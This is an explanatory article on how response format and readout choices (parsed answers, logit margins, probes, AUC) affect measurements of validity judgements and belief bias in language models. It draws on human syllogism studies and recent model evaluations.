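# Response Format and Readout Choices When Measuring Validity Judgements in Language Models

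## What a validity measurement compares

An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are. To test how closely a large language model's verdicts on arguments follow validity, researchers give it many valid and many invalid arguments, record a response to each, and compare the two groups of responses. Psychologists ran the same test on people for decades before such models existed, and knew its main hazard, which is that people more readily call an argument valid when they already believe its conclusion. Language models show a similar tendency, so a difference between the two groups may come from the logic of the arguments or from the content of their conclusions. The experimenter's choice of which question to ask and which response to record can enlarge or hide a difference from either source.

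### Validity, soundness and believability

Validity depends on whether the conclusion follows from the premises, not on whether either is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and so all toasters are time-travel devices. The premises are false, but the argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if they were true. A *sound* argument is valid and has true premises, which guarantees a true conclusion. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, but it does not guarantee one.

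*Believability*, which some papers call plausibility, is whether the conclusion agrees with what people know about the real world. A reader can judge it without looking at the premises, which is why it can interfere with judgements of validity.

Most of the experiments use *syllogisms*, arguments with two premises and a conclusion that relate three terms through "all", "no", "some" or "some … not". Validity and believability combine in four ways, and Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, filled all four cells with a handful of sentences about cigarettes. In slightly shortened wording:

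| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. |
| **Invalid** | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. |

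Each of the two premise pairs here occurs once with each of the two conclusions. Someone who read only the premises or only the conclusions could not tell which arguments are valid. Many later datasets lack this property.

No design can remove one asymmetry between the cells. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, because true premises would make the conclusion true. The valid, unbelievable cell therefore always contains premises that a reader may find odd. In the cigarette set, the same odd premises also appear in the invalid, believable cell, so their oddness at least does not reveal whether the argument is valid.

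Twenty-four undergraduates read short prose passages that contained such premises and said whether a given conclusion necessarily followed. When the conclusion was believable, they accepted 92% of the valid arguments and 92% of the invalid ones. When it was unbelievable, they accepted 46% of the valid arguments and 8% of the invalid ones. The tendency to call believable conclusions valid and unbelievable ones invalid is called *belief bias*, or a content effect. The exact tie at 92% is probably partly due to the small sample, since participants in two further experiments, with 64 and 32 people, accepted 66% and 67% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. In all three experiments, believability affected acceptance of invalid arguments more than acceptance of valid ones. The materials may be partly responsible, since other volunteers gave the "unbelievable" conclusions from the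 first experiment average ratings between 2.75 and 3.81 on a seven-point scale, not far below the midpoint of 4.

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave new syllogisms to people and to several language models. The main pattern in both was a strong lean towards answering "valid" when the conclusion fitted expectations. The four-cell design has since become standard. Task 11 of the 2026 round of SemEval, a series of public competitions in language processing, labels every syllogism for validity and plausibility. One entrant's paper, *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), reports that about a quarter of the 960 training items fall in each cell.

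### From the argument to the printed answer

With people, experimenters can record a spoken or written answer and perhaps a response time. They can measure a language model at more points, and a basic account of how the model works explains where those points are.

A model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, the token's *logit*, and a higher logit makes that token a more likely continuation. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability of coming next is

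$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If "valid" has a logit of 3.2 and "invalid" a logit of 2.2, then "valid" is $e^{1} \approx 2.7$ times as probable, whatever the other tokens' logits are. The software picks a token from this distribution, often the most probable one, adds it to the text and repeats.

To compute the logits, the model first turns each token into a list of numbers and then passes these lists through a stack of *layers* (64 in one of the models discussed below). Each layer updates the list at every position, partly with information from other positions. The updated lists are the model's *activations*, one for each layer and position. A fixed set of weights then turns the last layer's activation at the final position into the logits for the next token.

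The activation at a given token depends only on that token and the text before it. If the premises come first in the prompt, the activations over them cannot depend on the conclusion, so a verdict that takes both into account cannot appear until the model processes the conclusion. If the question comes last, the activations over the argument are the same whether the question is about validity or truth.

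The whole route, then, is:

argument → prompt → activations → logits → printed answer

A *readout* is the quantity that an experimenter counts as the model's judgement, and it can be taken at any stage after the prompt. At the last stage, it is the printed word. One step earlier, it can be the difference between the logits of two answer words, such as "yes" and "no". Earlier still, it can be the output of a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. The prompt is also worth scoring on its own, without any model, to find out how much its wording reveals about the correct answer.

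These readouts can disagree. Each stage of the computation works only with what the previous stage passes on, so a distinction present at an early stage can be lost at a later one. When the experimenter allows only two answer words, the printed answer depends only on the sign of the difference between their logits. The activations can therefore distinguish valid from invalid arguments, and the size of the logit difference can too, while the printed answer is the same for both because the sign doesn't change.

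### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and AUC

Accuracy combines performance on valid and invalid arguments, so it helps to measure the two separately. The *hit rate* $H$ is the share of valid arguments that the model calls valid. The *false-alarm rate* $F$ is the share of invalid arguments that it calls valid. With equal numbers of valid and invalid arguments, accuracy is $(H + 1 - F)/2$. Accuracy is therefore 50% both for a model that calls every argument valid ($H = F = 1$) and for one that calls none valid ($H = F = 0$).

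In the first experiment by Evans and colleagues, students had a hit rate of 0.92 and a false-alarm rate of 0.92 for believable conclusions, so they did not distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones. For unbelievable conclusions the rates were 0.46 and 0.08, so the students distinguished them much better even though they accepted far fewer valid arguments.

Both rates depend on where the line between "valid" and "invalid" falls. If the readout is a graded score, there is a way to do without the line. Suppose a model gives four valid and four invalid arguments these scores, where a positive score means "valid":

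| | Scores |
|---|---|
| Valid arguments | 3.1, 2.4, 1.9, 0.7 |
| Invalid arguments | 2.0, 1.2, 0.5, −0.3 |

All four valid arguments score above zero, so $H = 1$. Three of the four invalid ones do too, so $F = 0.75$, and accuracy is 62.5%. Now pair every valid argument with every invalid one, which makes 16 pairs. The valid argument has the higher score in 13 of them; the exceptions are 1.9 against 2.0, and 0.7 against both 2.0 and 1.2. The share $13/16 \approx 0.81$ is the *AUC*, short for "area under the curve", after a graph that gives the same number. In general, for $n_v$ valid arguments with scores $s_i$ and $n_u$ invalid ones with scores $t_j$,

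$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_v n_u}\sum_{i,j}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i > t_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = t_j]\right).$$

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen valid argument scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that every valid argument scores higher than every invalid one.

Adding 1 to all eight scores makes them all positive, so the model calls every argument valid and accuracy falls to 50%. Subtracting 1.5 from the original scores instead changes $H$ to 0.75 and $F$ to 0.25, and accuracy rises to 75%. The AUC stays at 0.81 in both cases because shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change their order. Such a shift is an *answer offset*, a general lean towards one answer. A model can therefore have a high AUC and still give useless answers. We also can't tell from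 the AUC *why* the valid arguments score higher. If their conclusions were more believable on average, a model that scored arguments only on believability would also get a good AUC.

### Two sets of materials

Two recent studies supply much of the evidence on how readouts behave, and they set up the comparison in different ways.

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025; published in Findings of ACL 2026, July 2026) uses 1,280 syllogisms. They come from a multiple-choice set in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* (Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi, 2024), in which a model had to pick what follows from two premises. Each premise can take one of four forms, and the three terms can be arranged in four ways, which gives $4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$ kinds of premise pair. The 2025 study fills each kind with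 ten sets of related nouns, such as labradors, dogs and canines, and uses each set twice, once with a conclusion that is true in the real world and once with a false one. It therefore varies believability deliberately, by whether the conclusion is true or false rather than by a rating.

Of the 64 kinds of premise pair, 27 have at least one valid conclusion and 37 have none. That count assumes that every noun applies to something. For example, "All labradors are canines, all labradors are dogs, so some dogs are canines" is valid only if there are labradors. The researchers used a valid conclusion for each of the 27 kinds and an invalid one for each of the 37, so about 42% of the arguments are valid. Because the premise pair determines the label, someone who had learned which 27 kinds have valid conclusions could in principle label every argument correctly without reading its conclusion, which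 is not possible with the cigarette arguments.

The labels are also based on logical form. One of the study's invalid but believable examples is "No dogs are cats, no canines are cats, so some dogs are canines." Its form is invalid, and most logicians would agree with the label. But dogs are canines by definition, so a reader who considers what the words mean could object that the conclusion cannot be false. A model that answered "valid" might be applying this looser notion of "must be true" or simply endorsing a familiar fact, and the answer to this item doesn't show which.

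The study covers ten models from three families, Qwen-2.5, Qwen-3 and Gemma-3, with 4 to 32 billion *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. Each model answers "valid" or "invalid", either at once or after writing out its reasoning. Bertolazzi and colleagues report accuracy for each of the four cells. Accuracy on valid arguments is $H$, and accuracy on invalid ones is $1 - F$. When Qwen2.5-32B answered at once, it had a hit rate of 1.00 and a false-alarm rate of 0.33 for believable conclusions, compared with 0.61 and 0.02 for unbelievable ones. The model was biased in the same direction as the 1983 students but discriminated much better. These rates come from the 30% of items held out for testing. The percentages are consistent with cells of 75 to 120 arguments, so one changed answer would move a rate by about one percentage point.

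*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) uses longer arguments, taken from a corpus that Zhou, Wang and colleagues generated with OpenAI's GPT-5 in *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025). The corpus contains 30 proof structures of 8 to 16 steps, each repeated in 20 subject areas with the same logic but different words. In one weather version, the premises, paraphrased, are that converging moisture brings thunderclouds, thunderclouds bring heavy rain, temperatures drop wherever a cold front passes, moisture is converging over the city, and a cold front is passing the airport. It follows that there is heavy rain and that temperatures drop at the airport.

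Each of the 600 English arguments appears twice, once with its true conclusion and once with a *foil*, a conclusion changed by one small edit so that it no longer follows from the premises. This gives 1,200 trials, half of them valid. The edit turns an assertion into a denial or the reverse in 527 foils, replaces one named thing with another in 46, and swaps parts between the two halves of the sentence in 27. Each prompt contains the premises, the candidate conclusion and a question about whether the conclusion follows, with YES and NO as the permitted answers. The main models are four sizes of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, Phi-3.5-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B are in both studies.

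The same premises appear with both a valid conclusion and a foil, so the premises alone cannot reveal the label. The conclusion alone might reveal it, because an edited sentence can read a little strangely. Believability in the sense of the four-cell design is not a factor, because general knowledge does not settle whether temperatures are dropping at an unnamed airport, and Villuri and colleagues did not vary how well conclusions fit the known world. Their trials can show whether a readout separates valid from invalid conclusions, but they cannot provide a belief-bias score.

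"Invalid" also means something different in the two sets. Most of the flipped conclusions in the proof set contradict their premises, because premises that imply a statement rule out its denial. The invalid syllogisms all have conclusions that their premises leave undecided. Each of the four sentence forms has its exact denial among the other three ("all" against "some … not", "no" against "some"), so premises that refuted a conclusion would imply its denial, and the premise pair would then be one of the 27 with something to infer. A model that only detected contradictions would do well on the proof trials, but detecting them would not help it with the syllogisms.

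## Asking the model to judge, choose or produce a conclusion

An experimenter can use the premises "No artists are bakers" and "All bakers are chemists" in three kinds of task. In a judging task, which psychologists call "evaluation", the experimenter adds a conclusion, such as "No artists are chemists", and asks whether it follows. In a choosing task, the experimenter lists several conclusions, usually including "nothing follows", and asks which one is right. In a producing task, the experimenter gives only the premises and asks what follows.

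Producing a conclusion can be much harder than judging one, because it requires finding the sentence rather than checking one that is given. "Some chemists are not artists" follows from these premises, but Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023) note in *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* that people gave this answer only 3% of the time, even when they could pick it from a list. Most picked "No artists are chemists", which does not follow.

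"Nothing follows" is an especially demanding answer. A syllogism's conclusion relates two terms, in either order, through one of four sentence forms, so there are eight candidates. To answer "nothing follows" correctly, a model must in effect reject all eight, while a judge of an invalid argument rejects only one. If a model wrongly accepts a single invalid conclusion with probability $f$, and its errors on the eight are independent, it rejects them all with probability

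$$(1-f)^8.$$

This is 66% for $f = 0.05$, 43% for $f = 0.10$ and 17% for $f = 0.20$. Real errors tend to occur together, which makes the drop less steep. Still, a model with a fairly low false-alarm rate when judging conclusions can do badly when the right answer is "nothing follows".

### Believability without a given conclusion

In a judging task, the experimenter sets believability by changing the conclusion. Deleting the conclusions from the four cigarette arguments of Evans and colleagues leaves only two problems, one for each premise pair. One pair entails that some addictive things are not cigarettes, which is believable, and the other entails that some cigarettes are not addictive, which isn't. Since both pairs have a valid conclusion, the design no longer includes the invalid conditions.

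To restore the invalid conditions, the experimenter needs premises from which nothing follows, such as "All flowers have petals; roses have petals." The correct response is "nothing follows", and the tempting one is "Roses are flowers", which is true. "All cats have fur; dogs have fur" has the same form, but the tempting conclusion, "Dogs are cats", is false. Each item is classed as believable or unbelievable by the conclusion the experimenter expects people to draw, so someone tempted by a different conclusion is not in the intended condition.

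The task also changes which errors are possible. A model that misjudges a valid argument has called it invalid, but a model asked to produce the conclusion may write a wrong one or none, and the experimenter must decide whether to count these as the same mistake.

### Belief bias in judging and producing

*The belief-bias effect in the production and evaluation of logical conclusions* (Markovits and Nantel, 1989) compared judging conclusions with producing them. Markovits and Nantel expected less belief bias in production because people cannot write a conclusion while ignoring the premises. Of their 186 French-speaking university students, 43 judged conclusions to belief-laden problems, 51 judged conclusions to neutral ones, 44 produced conclusions for belief-laden problems and 48 produced them for neutral ones. The instructions told everyone to suppose that the premises were true. Students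 who judged conclusions were to circle YES only if the conclusion followed unequivocally, and those who produced conclusions were to write NONE if nothing followed.

Each questionnaire had eight syllogisms that began with a premise of the form "All A are B". In the belief-laden version, logic and belief always conflicted. Four problems had a valid but unbelievable conclusion, such as "cigarettes are good for the health", and four had a believable conclusion that did not follow, such as "roses are flowers". The neutral version replaced the familiar subject with an unfamiliar one, as in "ramadions are good for the health".

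A student got one point for each response that went with belief, up to eight. Because belief and logic always conflicted, this "belief score" is simply a count of errors. On the neutral problems a point went to the equivalent response, which was also an error. The mean scores were as follows, with a maximum of 2 for each form and 8 overall:

| Second premise | Correct response | Judging, neutral | Judging, belief-laden | Producing, neutral | Producing, belief-laden |
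|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C is A | C is B | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| C is not B | C is not A | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| C is B | nothing follows | 0.86 | 1.23 | 0.79 | 1.48 |
| C is not A | nothing follows | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| **All eight problems** | | **2.36** | **3.05** | **2.39** | **3.89** |

Belief-laden content raised the score by 0.69 points when participants judged conclusions and by 1.50 when they produced them. The overall effect of content was significant ($F(1,170) = 20.39$, $p < .01$), and scores were somewhat higher for production ($F(1,170) = 3.94$, $p < .05$). But no interaction was significant, so the experiment does not establish that belief matters more in production. The two increases differ by 0.81 points, and the reported statistics imply a standard error of about 0.5 for that difference. Markovits and Nantel called the bias "more pervasive" in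 production, partly because five of the eight problems showed a significant effect there and only two did in judging, but counting significant results is a weaker test than testing the interaction. The data did not support their original expectation that production would show less bias than judging.

The comparison also rests on the assumption, stated by Markovits and Nantel, that someone who produces a conclusion would judge it valid and would judge a different conclusion invalid. For people, the first part seems fairly safe, but the second is much less so because premises can have several valid conclusions and a person usually writes down only one.

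Two studies provide direct evidence against assuming that people reject every conclusion they don't produce or choose. Hardman and Payne (1995), in *Problem difficulty and response format in syllogistic reasoning*, found that people often correctly accept valid "Some … not" conclusions but rarely produce them, even after evaluating them elsewhere. Brand and Ragni (2023), in *Effect of Response Format on Syllogistic Reasoning*, let 100 people tick every conclusion they thought followed. When people ticked a "some" conclusion, they also ticked a "some … not" conclusion 58% of the time. Had they been allowed only one answer, a researcher making this assumption would have counted the other conclusion as rejected.

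This matters for the 1989 result. In problems where C is not B and the valid conclusion is that C is not A, belief had no harmful effect on judging but raised the production score by 0.31. Hardly any of the students asked to produce a conclusion wrote the believable opposite, but the share who gave no firm conclusion rose from 32% to 46%. The scoring treated all of them as if they would have rejected the valid conclusion, though some might have accepted it if they had seen it. These problems account for 0.39 of the 0.81-point gap between the tasks. Another 0.32 is harder to dismiss because it comes from problems like the one about roses, where students wrote the believable, invalid conclusion.

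Morley, Evans and Handley (2004), in *Belief bias and figural bias in syllogistic reasoning*, got a different result. They tested for both belief bias and *figural bias*, the influence of the order of terms in the premises. For example, given premises that run from A to B and from B to C, people prefer a conclusion that runs from A to C. They found belief bias but no figural bias in two experiments where people judged conclusions, and the reverse in two where people produced them.

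Their explanation is that people reason in different directions. In *backward reasoning*, a person starts with the given conclusion and checks whether the premises can support it, so the conclusion's believability can influence the rest of the reasoning. In *forward reasoning*, the person combines the premises and sees what follows, so the order of the terms matters and there is no conclusion to believe or disbelieve until late in the process. *Belief bias, logical reasoning and presentation order on the syllogistic evaluation task* (Lambell, Evans and Handley) cites related evidence from the 1983 experiments, in which participants thinking aloud were more influenced by belief when they referred to the conclusion first and reasoned better when they referred to the premises first.

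The division is probably too simple. Stupple and Ball (2005), in *An Inspection-Time Analysis of Figural Effects and Processing Direction in Syllogistic Reasoning*, hid the parts of each syllogism until the participant pointed a mouse at them, and timed each look. When 41 students judged given conclusions, they still spent longer on premises in the awkward order (B to A, then C to B) than in the easy one, an average of 6.1 seconds against 5.1. This suggests that they did some forward reasoning while judging. However, the arguments were about professions and hobbies, so the experiment provides little evidence about belief.

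I would not use either the 1989 or the 2004 study to predict what a language model will do. Together they show that the size of a belief effect in one task poorly predicts its size in another, and that the effect can appear in one task but not another.

The choice can also be between arguments. Trippas, Verde and Handley (2014), in *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, showed people two syllogisms at once and asked which was valid. A general tendency to answer "valid" doesn't help in this task, because people must pick one of the two. The first two experiments showed no belief bias. It appeared in later experiments, after the display was changed so that people could view only one set of premises. The layout of a forced-choice task can apparently matter as much as the use of forced choice itself.

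### Multiple-choice studies of language models

Several early studies of syllogisms in language models asked the model to choose a conclusion. Their scores come from models that are now several generations old, but their designs show the effects of this format.

Eisape and colleagues tested Google's PaLM 2 models and Meta's Llama 2 on all 64 kinds of premise pair, using 30 sets of nouns. The prompt listed the eight possible conclusions and "nothing follows" in random order, and ended with an instruction to think step by step. The researchers sampled 30 continuations per problem, searched each for one of the nine answers, and took the most frequent answer. The PaLM 2 models almost never chose "nothing follows", although it was correct for 37 of the 64 kinds, so the main analyses cover only the other 27. The nouns in each set had no obvious connection (for example, hunters, analysts and swimmers),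 so the study did not test belief bias.

An appendix compares this method with two others on the same PaLM 2 models. In one, the model wrote nothing, and the researchers scored each of the nine answers by how much the prompt raised its probability:

$$\text{score}(c) = \log P(c \mid \text{prompt}) - \log P(c).$$

Subtracting the second term stops a conclusion from scoring highest just because its wording is common. The other method presented the eight conclusions one at a time and compared the scores of "valid" and "invalid". It recorded "nothing follows" if no conclusion reached a 50% probability of being valid. Written reasoning gave the highest accuracy where a conclusion did follow. But only the one-at-a-time judgements often produced "nothing follows" where that was correct, and scoring the whole list did much worse than either. The same model can therefore appear unable or fairly able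 to recognise that nothing follows, depending on the task. Part of the improvement could come from a general bias towards answering "invalid", which would produce "nothing follows" without any logical reasoning.

The NeuBAROCO dataset, developed from a Japanese test of human reasoning, includes both judging and choosing tasks. Its 2023 version had 375 problems in which a model classified a given conclusion as entailed by the premises, contradicted by them, or neither. *Exploring Reasoning Biases in Large Language Models Through Syllogism* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2024) used an expanded version with 790 such problems, plus 80 test problems in which the model chose among five conclusions by number. The three-way judgement has an advantage over valid/invalid because it distinguishes conclusions that the premises rule out from those they leave open.

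On the multiple-choice problems in English, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 correctly answered 72.5% of those that agreed with common sense and 25% of those that violated it. In Japanese, the figures were 40% and 35%. GPT-4 scored 90% and 80% in English, and 97.5% and 100% in Japanese. The scores imply that only 20 problems violated common sense, so one answer changes a score in that group by five points. The group is also broader than problems with unbelievable conclusions, because a single odd premise was enough to put a problem in it. People did slightly better on this group, at 59.7% against 51.2%. I think the large English gap for GPT-3.5 is a warning about that model, but not a measure of belief bias comparable with one from a four-cell judging experiment.

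Bertolazzi and colleagues also gave models nine options in their 2024 study, and varied believability. Their design had the same problem of missing invalid cells. The believable set covered all 64 kinds of premise pair, but the unbelievable set covered only the 27 with a valid conclusion. With step-by-step prompting, Meta's LLaMA-3 8B got 70.7% of the valid problems right when the conclusion was believable and 52.6% when it was not. It got 0.8% right when nothing followed from the premises. The difference between the first two scores shows an effect of content, but not whether the model was also more willing to accept *invalid* conclusions when they were believable, which is where Evans and colleagues found the larger effect in people. In 2025, the group reused its premise pairs but asked models to judge conclusions, and covered all four combinations of validity and believability.

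The scoring rule was also a problem, because a model could list several conclusions and be marked correct if at least one was right. After additional training on the task, the small model Pythia-1.4B scored 93% on the believable set, yet 74% of its answers were self-contradictory. Nearly all of those combined "nothing follows" with some conclusion, and such an answer can be marked correct whether or not something follows. A task that asks the model to choose needs to allow only one option, and the scorer needs to enforce that limit.

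### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, show that models' reluctance to answer "nothing follows" can depend heavily on the prompt. Models could choose a conclusion, its negation, or neither. Without examples, GPT-4 was right on every problem where a conclusion followed and on 44% of those where neither did. With eight worked examples, its accuracy on the "neither" problems rose to 94%. Llama-3-70B went from 21% to 86% on these problems, but Llama-3-8B fell from 31% to zero, so examples do not always help. Similarly, Billman (2011), in *The Effect of response format on syllogistic reasoning*, found that people in a production task answered that there was no valid conclusion much more often when they were constantly reminded that this was possible.

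A broader comparison comes from Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* They put the same problems to five models as open questions, multiple-choice questions and true/false questions. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers on 300 deductive problems. In the last column, the models chose from five options and the right one was always "something else":

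| Model | Open question | True/false, "true" correct | True/false, "false" correct | "Something else" correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 67.7 | 97.0 | 83.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.7 | 16.3 | 92.7 | 10.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 36.3 | 99.3 | 19.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.7 | 77.3 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 37.7 | 36.3 | 19.3 | 23.7 |

Gemma leaned strongly towards "true" and GPT-3.5 towards "false". Testing only true statements would therefore make Gemma look almost perfect and GPT-3.5 very poor, even though GPT-3.5 did better on the open questions. The columns also have different chance levels, since guessing gives 50% on true/false questions and very little on open ones. These problems are not syllogisms and do not vary believability, so they can be used to compare formats but not to measure belief bias.

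Response formats also differ in how much reasoning they allow. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) examines models told not to reason before answering. On yes/no questions, accuracy stayed near 85% across several methods of suppressing reasoning. On open-ended questions, accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower with the strongest method than with the mildest, and the models still wrote out a good deal of reasoning. So if a model is better at producing conclusions than at judging them, the extra written reasoning may be why. A fair comparison should allow the same amount of written reasoning in both tasks.

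Even the safer half of the 1989 assumption needs testing for models. *RankAlign* (2025) discusses earlier work in which models disagreed with their own generated answers when asked to judge them. *UQ* (2025), a benchmark of unsolved questions, found that models that are better at generating answers are not always better at checking them.

The other half of the assumption has a simple mathematical problem, which *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) highlights. When a model generates an answer, all the correct answers share a total probability of at most 1. If premises have four valid conclusions, an ideal judge could give each a probability of 1 of being valid, but an ideal producer that treats them equally would write each only a quarter of the time. A low probability of writing a conclusion therefore doesn't show that the model judges it invalid.

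### Scoring conclusions that a model writes

When a model produces its own conclusion, a person or program must also grade whether it follows from the premises, whereas in a judging task the experimenter knows the correct response before the model answers. Researchers can mistake errors in this grading for findings about the model.

Villuri and colleagues ran into this when they asked models to write conclusions for their proof problems and trained probes to predict from the activations whether each conclusion was correct. The probes seemed to work. The researchers then trained a simple rival on ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness. It had no access to the model's activations. They compared AUCs on proof structures that neither predictor had seen in training:

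| How answers were graded | Ten visible features | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| AI judges, strict standard (4B model) | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| AI judges, lenient standard (4B model) | 0.970 | 0.837 |

Adding the activations to the visible features did not improve the prediction of correctness, because the models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, which anyone can recognize without checking the logic. A probe that picks up on length or completeness will therefore predict correctness quite well, even if the activations contain no information about validity.

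Keyword grading makes this worse. Suppose a program checks answers for words from the correct conclusion, "There is heavy rain and temperatures drop at the airport." The wrong answer "There is no heavy rain, but temperatures drop at the airport" contains all of them, while the correct answer "It is pouring, and the airport is getting colder" contains almost none. The grade therefore partly measures wording and length, which activations encode, so a probe can learn to predict the grade without learning anything about validity. Testing on new proof structures does not reveal this problem, because long answers contain more keywords there too. When Villuri and colleagues replaced the keywords with two AI judges, which agreed at least 99% of the time, the share of answers counted as strictly correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. At least 64% of the answers that originally passed were therefore not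 strictly correct.

A probe that reads the activations before the model starts its answer might still be detecting only that a problem is easy. At that point, four measures of a problem's difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted success better than any probe did.

Villuri and colleagues switched to one-word verdicts to avoid fragmentary answers. The correct answer, YES or NO, is fixed in advance, so scoring needs no judge or keyword list. The format also controls for difficulty, because each set of premises appears once with a valid conclusion and once with a foil. If a probe separates the valid conclusions from the foils, the length or polish of the model's answer cannot explain the result.

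When the model judges a given conclusion, the conclusion itself can provide cues, since it may look wrong even without its premises. Probes on such tasks therefore need their own controls. The verdict also depends on the model's bias towards one answer word and on whether it gives either word at all. This format also doesn't show what the model would have concluded by itself. In their multiple-choice study, Bertolazzi and colleagues examined the wrong conclusions that LLaMA-3 8B chose when nothing followed from the premises. About 83% were ones that a reasoner would pick by copying the premises' "all", "some" or "no" into the conclusion. YES and NO answers to one conclusion per premise pair would have shown that the model was wrong, but would have made this pattern much harder to spot.

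## Turning the model's output into a score

After asking a model for a verdict on a given conclusion, the experimenter must decide how to identify the verdict in its output. A program can search the written reply for a verdict, or the experimenter can compare the logits of two label words, the words offered as answers, and record either which is higher or the size of the difference. If the model's provider does not release logits, the experimenter can ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives each verdict. These methods can give the same model quite different scores.

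### Parsing free text

A free-form answer is the closest to what a user would see. To score it, a parser has to turn replies such as "Yes", "The conclusion follows" and "This is not a valid argument" into one of two verdicts. Simple parsers often do this badly. For *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) hand-labelled 2,070 replies from five chat models to multiple-choice opinion questions. String matching identified the chosen option in 55% of the test replies. A language model with 7 billion parameters identified it in 35% when given no examples, 72% when given four, 96% after training on 80 labelled replies and 99% after training on 1,000.

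Parsing failure rates also differ between models, which distorts comparisons. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often a regular expression (a text-search pattern) found no answer in replies to multiple-choice tests. On one set of science questions, it failed on 97.6% of replies from EuroLLM's 1.7-billion-parameter model and on none from the 9-billion-parameter one. The failure rate also varies by test. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it was 8.1% on the same science questions and 47.4% on a harder general test.

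Formatting errors can still lower the scores of stronger models. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) gave AI systems problems from a linguistics olympiad. The organisers' scorer compared answers by position, so one missing line could cause all the answers after it to be marked wrong. Repairing the format raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 points and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0. Other models gained nothing because their output was already formatted correctly.

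A second language model can extract the answers. *LogicSkills* (2026) used one for several logic tasks, including validity judgements, and then checked 100 extracted answers. Another model flagged five as doubtful, and a person reviewed those five and ten of the rest. The person found one clear error, caused by a model changing its answer partway through the reply, and one ambiguous case. That is good enough for most purposes, though no person checked the other 85.

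Some replies contain no verdict. The experimenter can count them as wrong or drop them, but should report how many there are in each group of arguments. Accuracy on invalid arguments equals $1 - F$ only if every reply contains a verdict, because a reply without one is neither a false alarm nor a correct rejection.

### Forced choice and the margin

Forced choice avoids missing verdicts by letting only the two label words compete. Let $h(x)$ be the model's final activation at the answer position for prompt $x$, after the last rescaling step. Each token $i$ has a fixed output vector $w_i$, and its logit is $w_i \cdot h(x)$. The *margin* is the logit of the affirmative label word minus that of the negative one:

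$$m(x) = w_{\text{yes}}\cdot h(x) - w_{\text{no}}\cdot h(x) = u \cdot h(x), \qquad u = w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}}.$$

Since $u$ is the same for every prompt, the margin measures how far the activation lies along one fixed direction. With all other tokens excluded, the probability of "yes" is

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m(x)}},$$

which is above one half exactly when $m(x)$ is positive. The forced-choice answer is therefore the sign of the margin.

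Suppose three arguments have margins of 6.0, 0.2 and −0.2, which correspond to "yes" probabilities of 99.8%, 55% and 45%. Forced choice records "yes" for the first two and "no" for the third, even though the second probability is much closer to the third than to the first.

Villuri and colleagues found an extreme case in the smallest model they tested, Qwen3-0.6B. All 1,200 of its margins were positive, so it answered YES every time and scored 50%. Yet the margins had an AUC of 0.887, because valid conclusions usually got larger margins than invalid ones.

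Forced choice can also produce an answer that the model was very unlikely to give. Probabilities of 0.60 for "yes" and 0.30 for "no" give a margin of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and so do probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.0001. In the second case, the model would almost always have produced something else if its answer had not been restricted. Recording the total probability of the two label words alongside the margin distinguishes these cases.

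### A change in the ranking of models

Villuri and colleagues scored three sizes of Qwen3 both ways on the same trials. The forced-choice YES counts below are calculated from the reported percentages of positive margins.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form accuracy | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Forced-choice accuracy | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Free-form replies with neither label word | 0 | 0 | 113 |
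| Free-form YES answers | 1,200 | 618 | 614 |
| Forced-choice YES answers | 1,200 | 558 | 637 |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |

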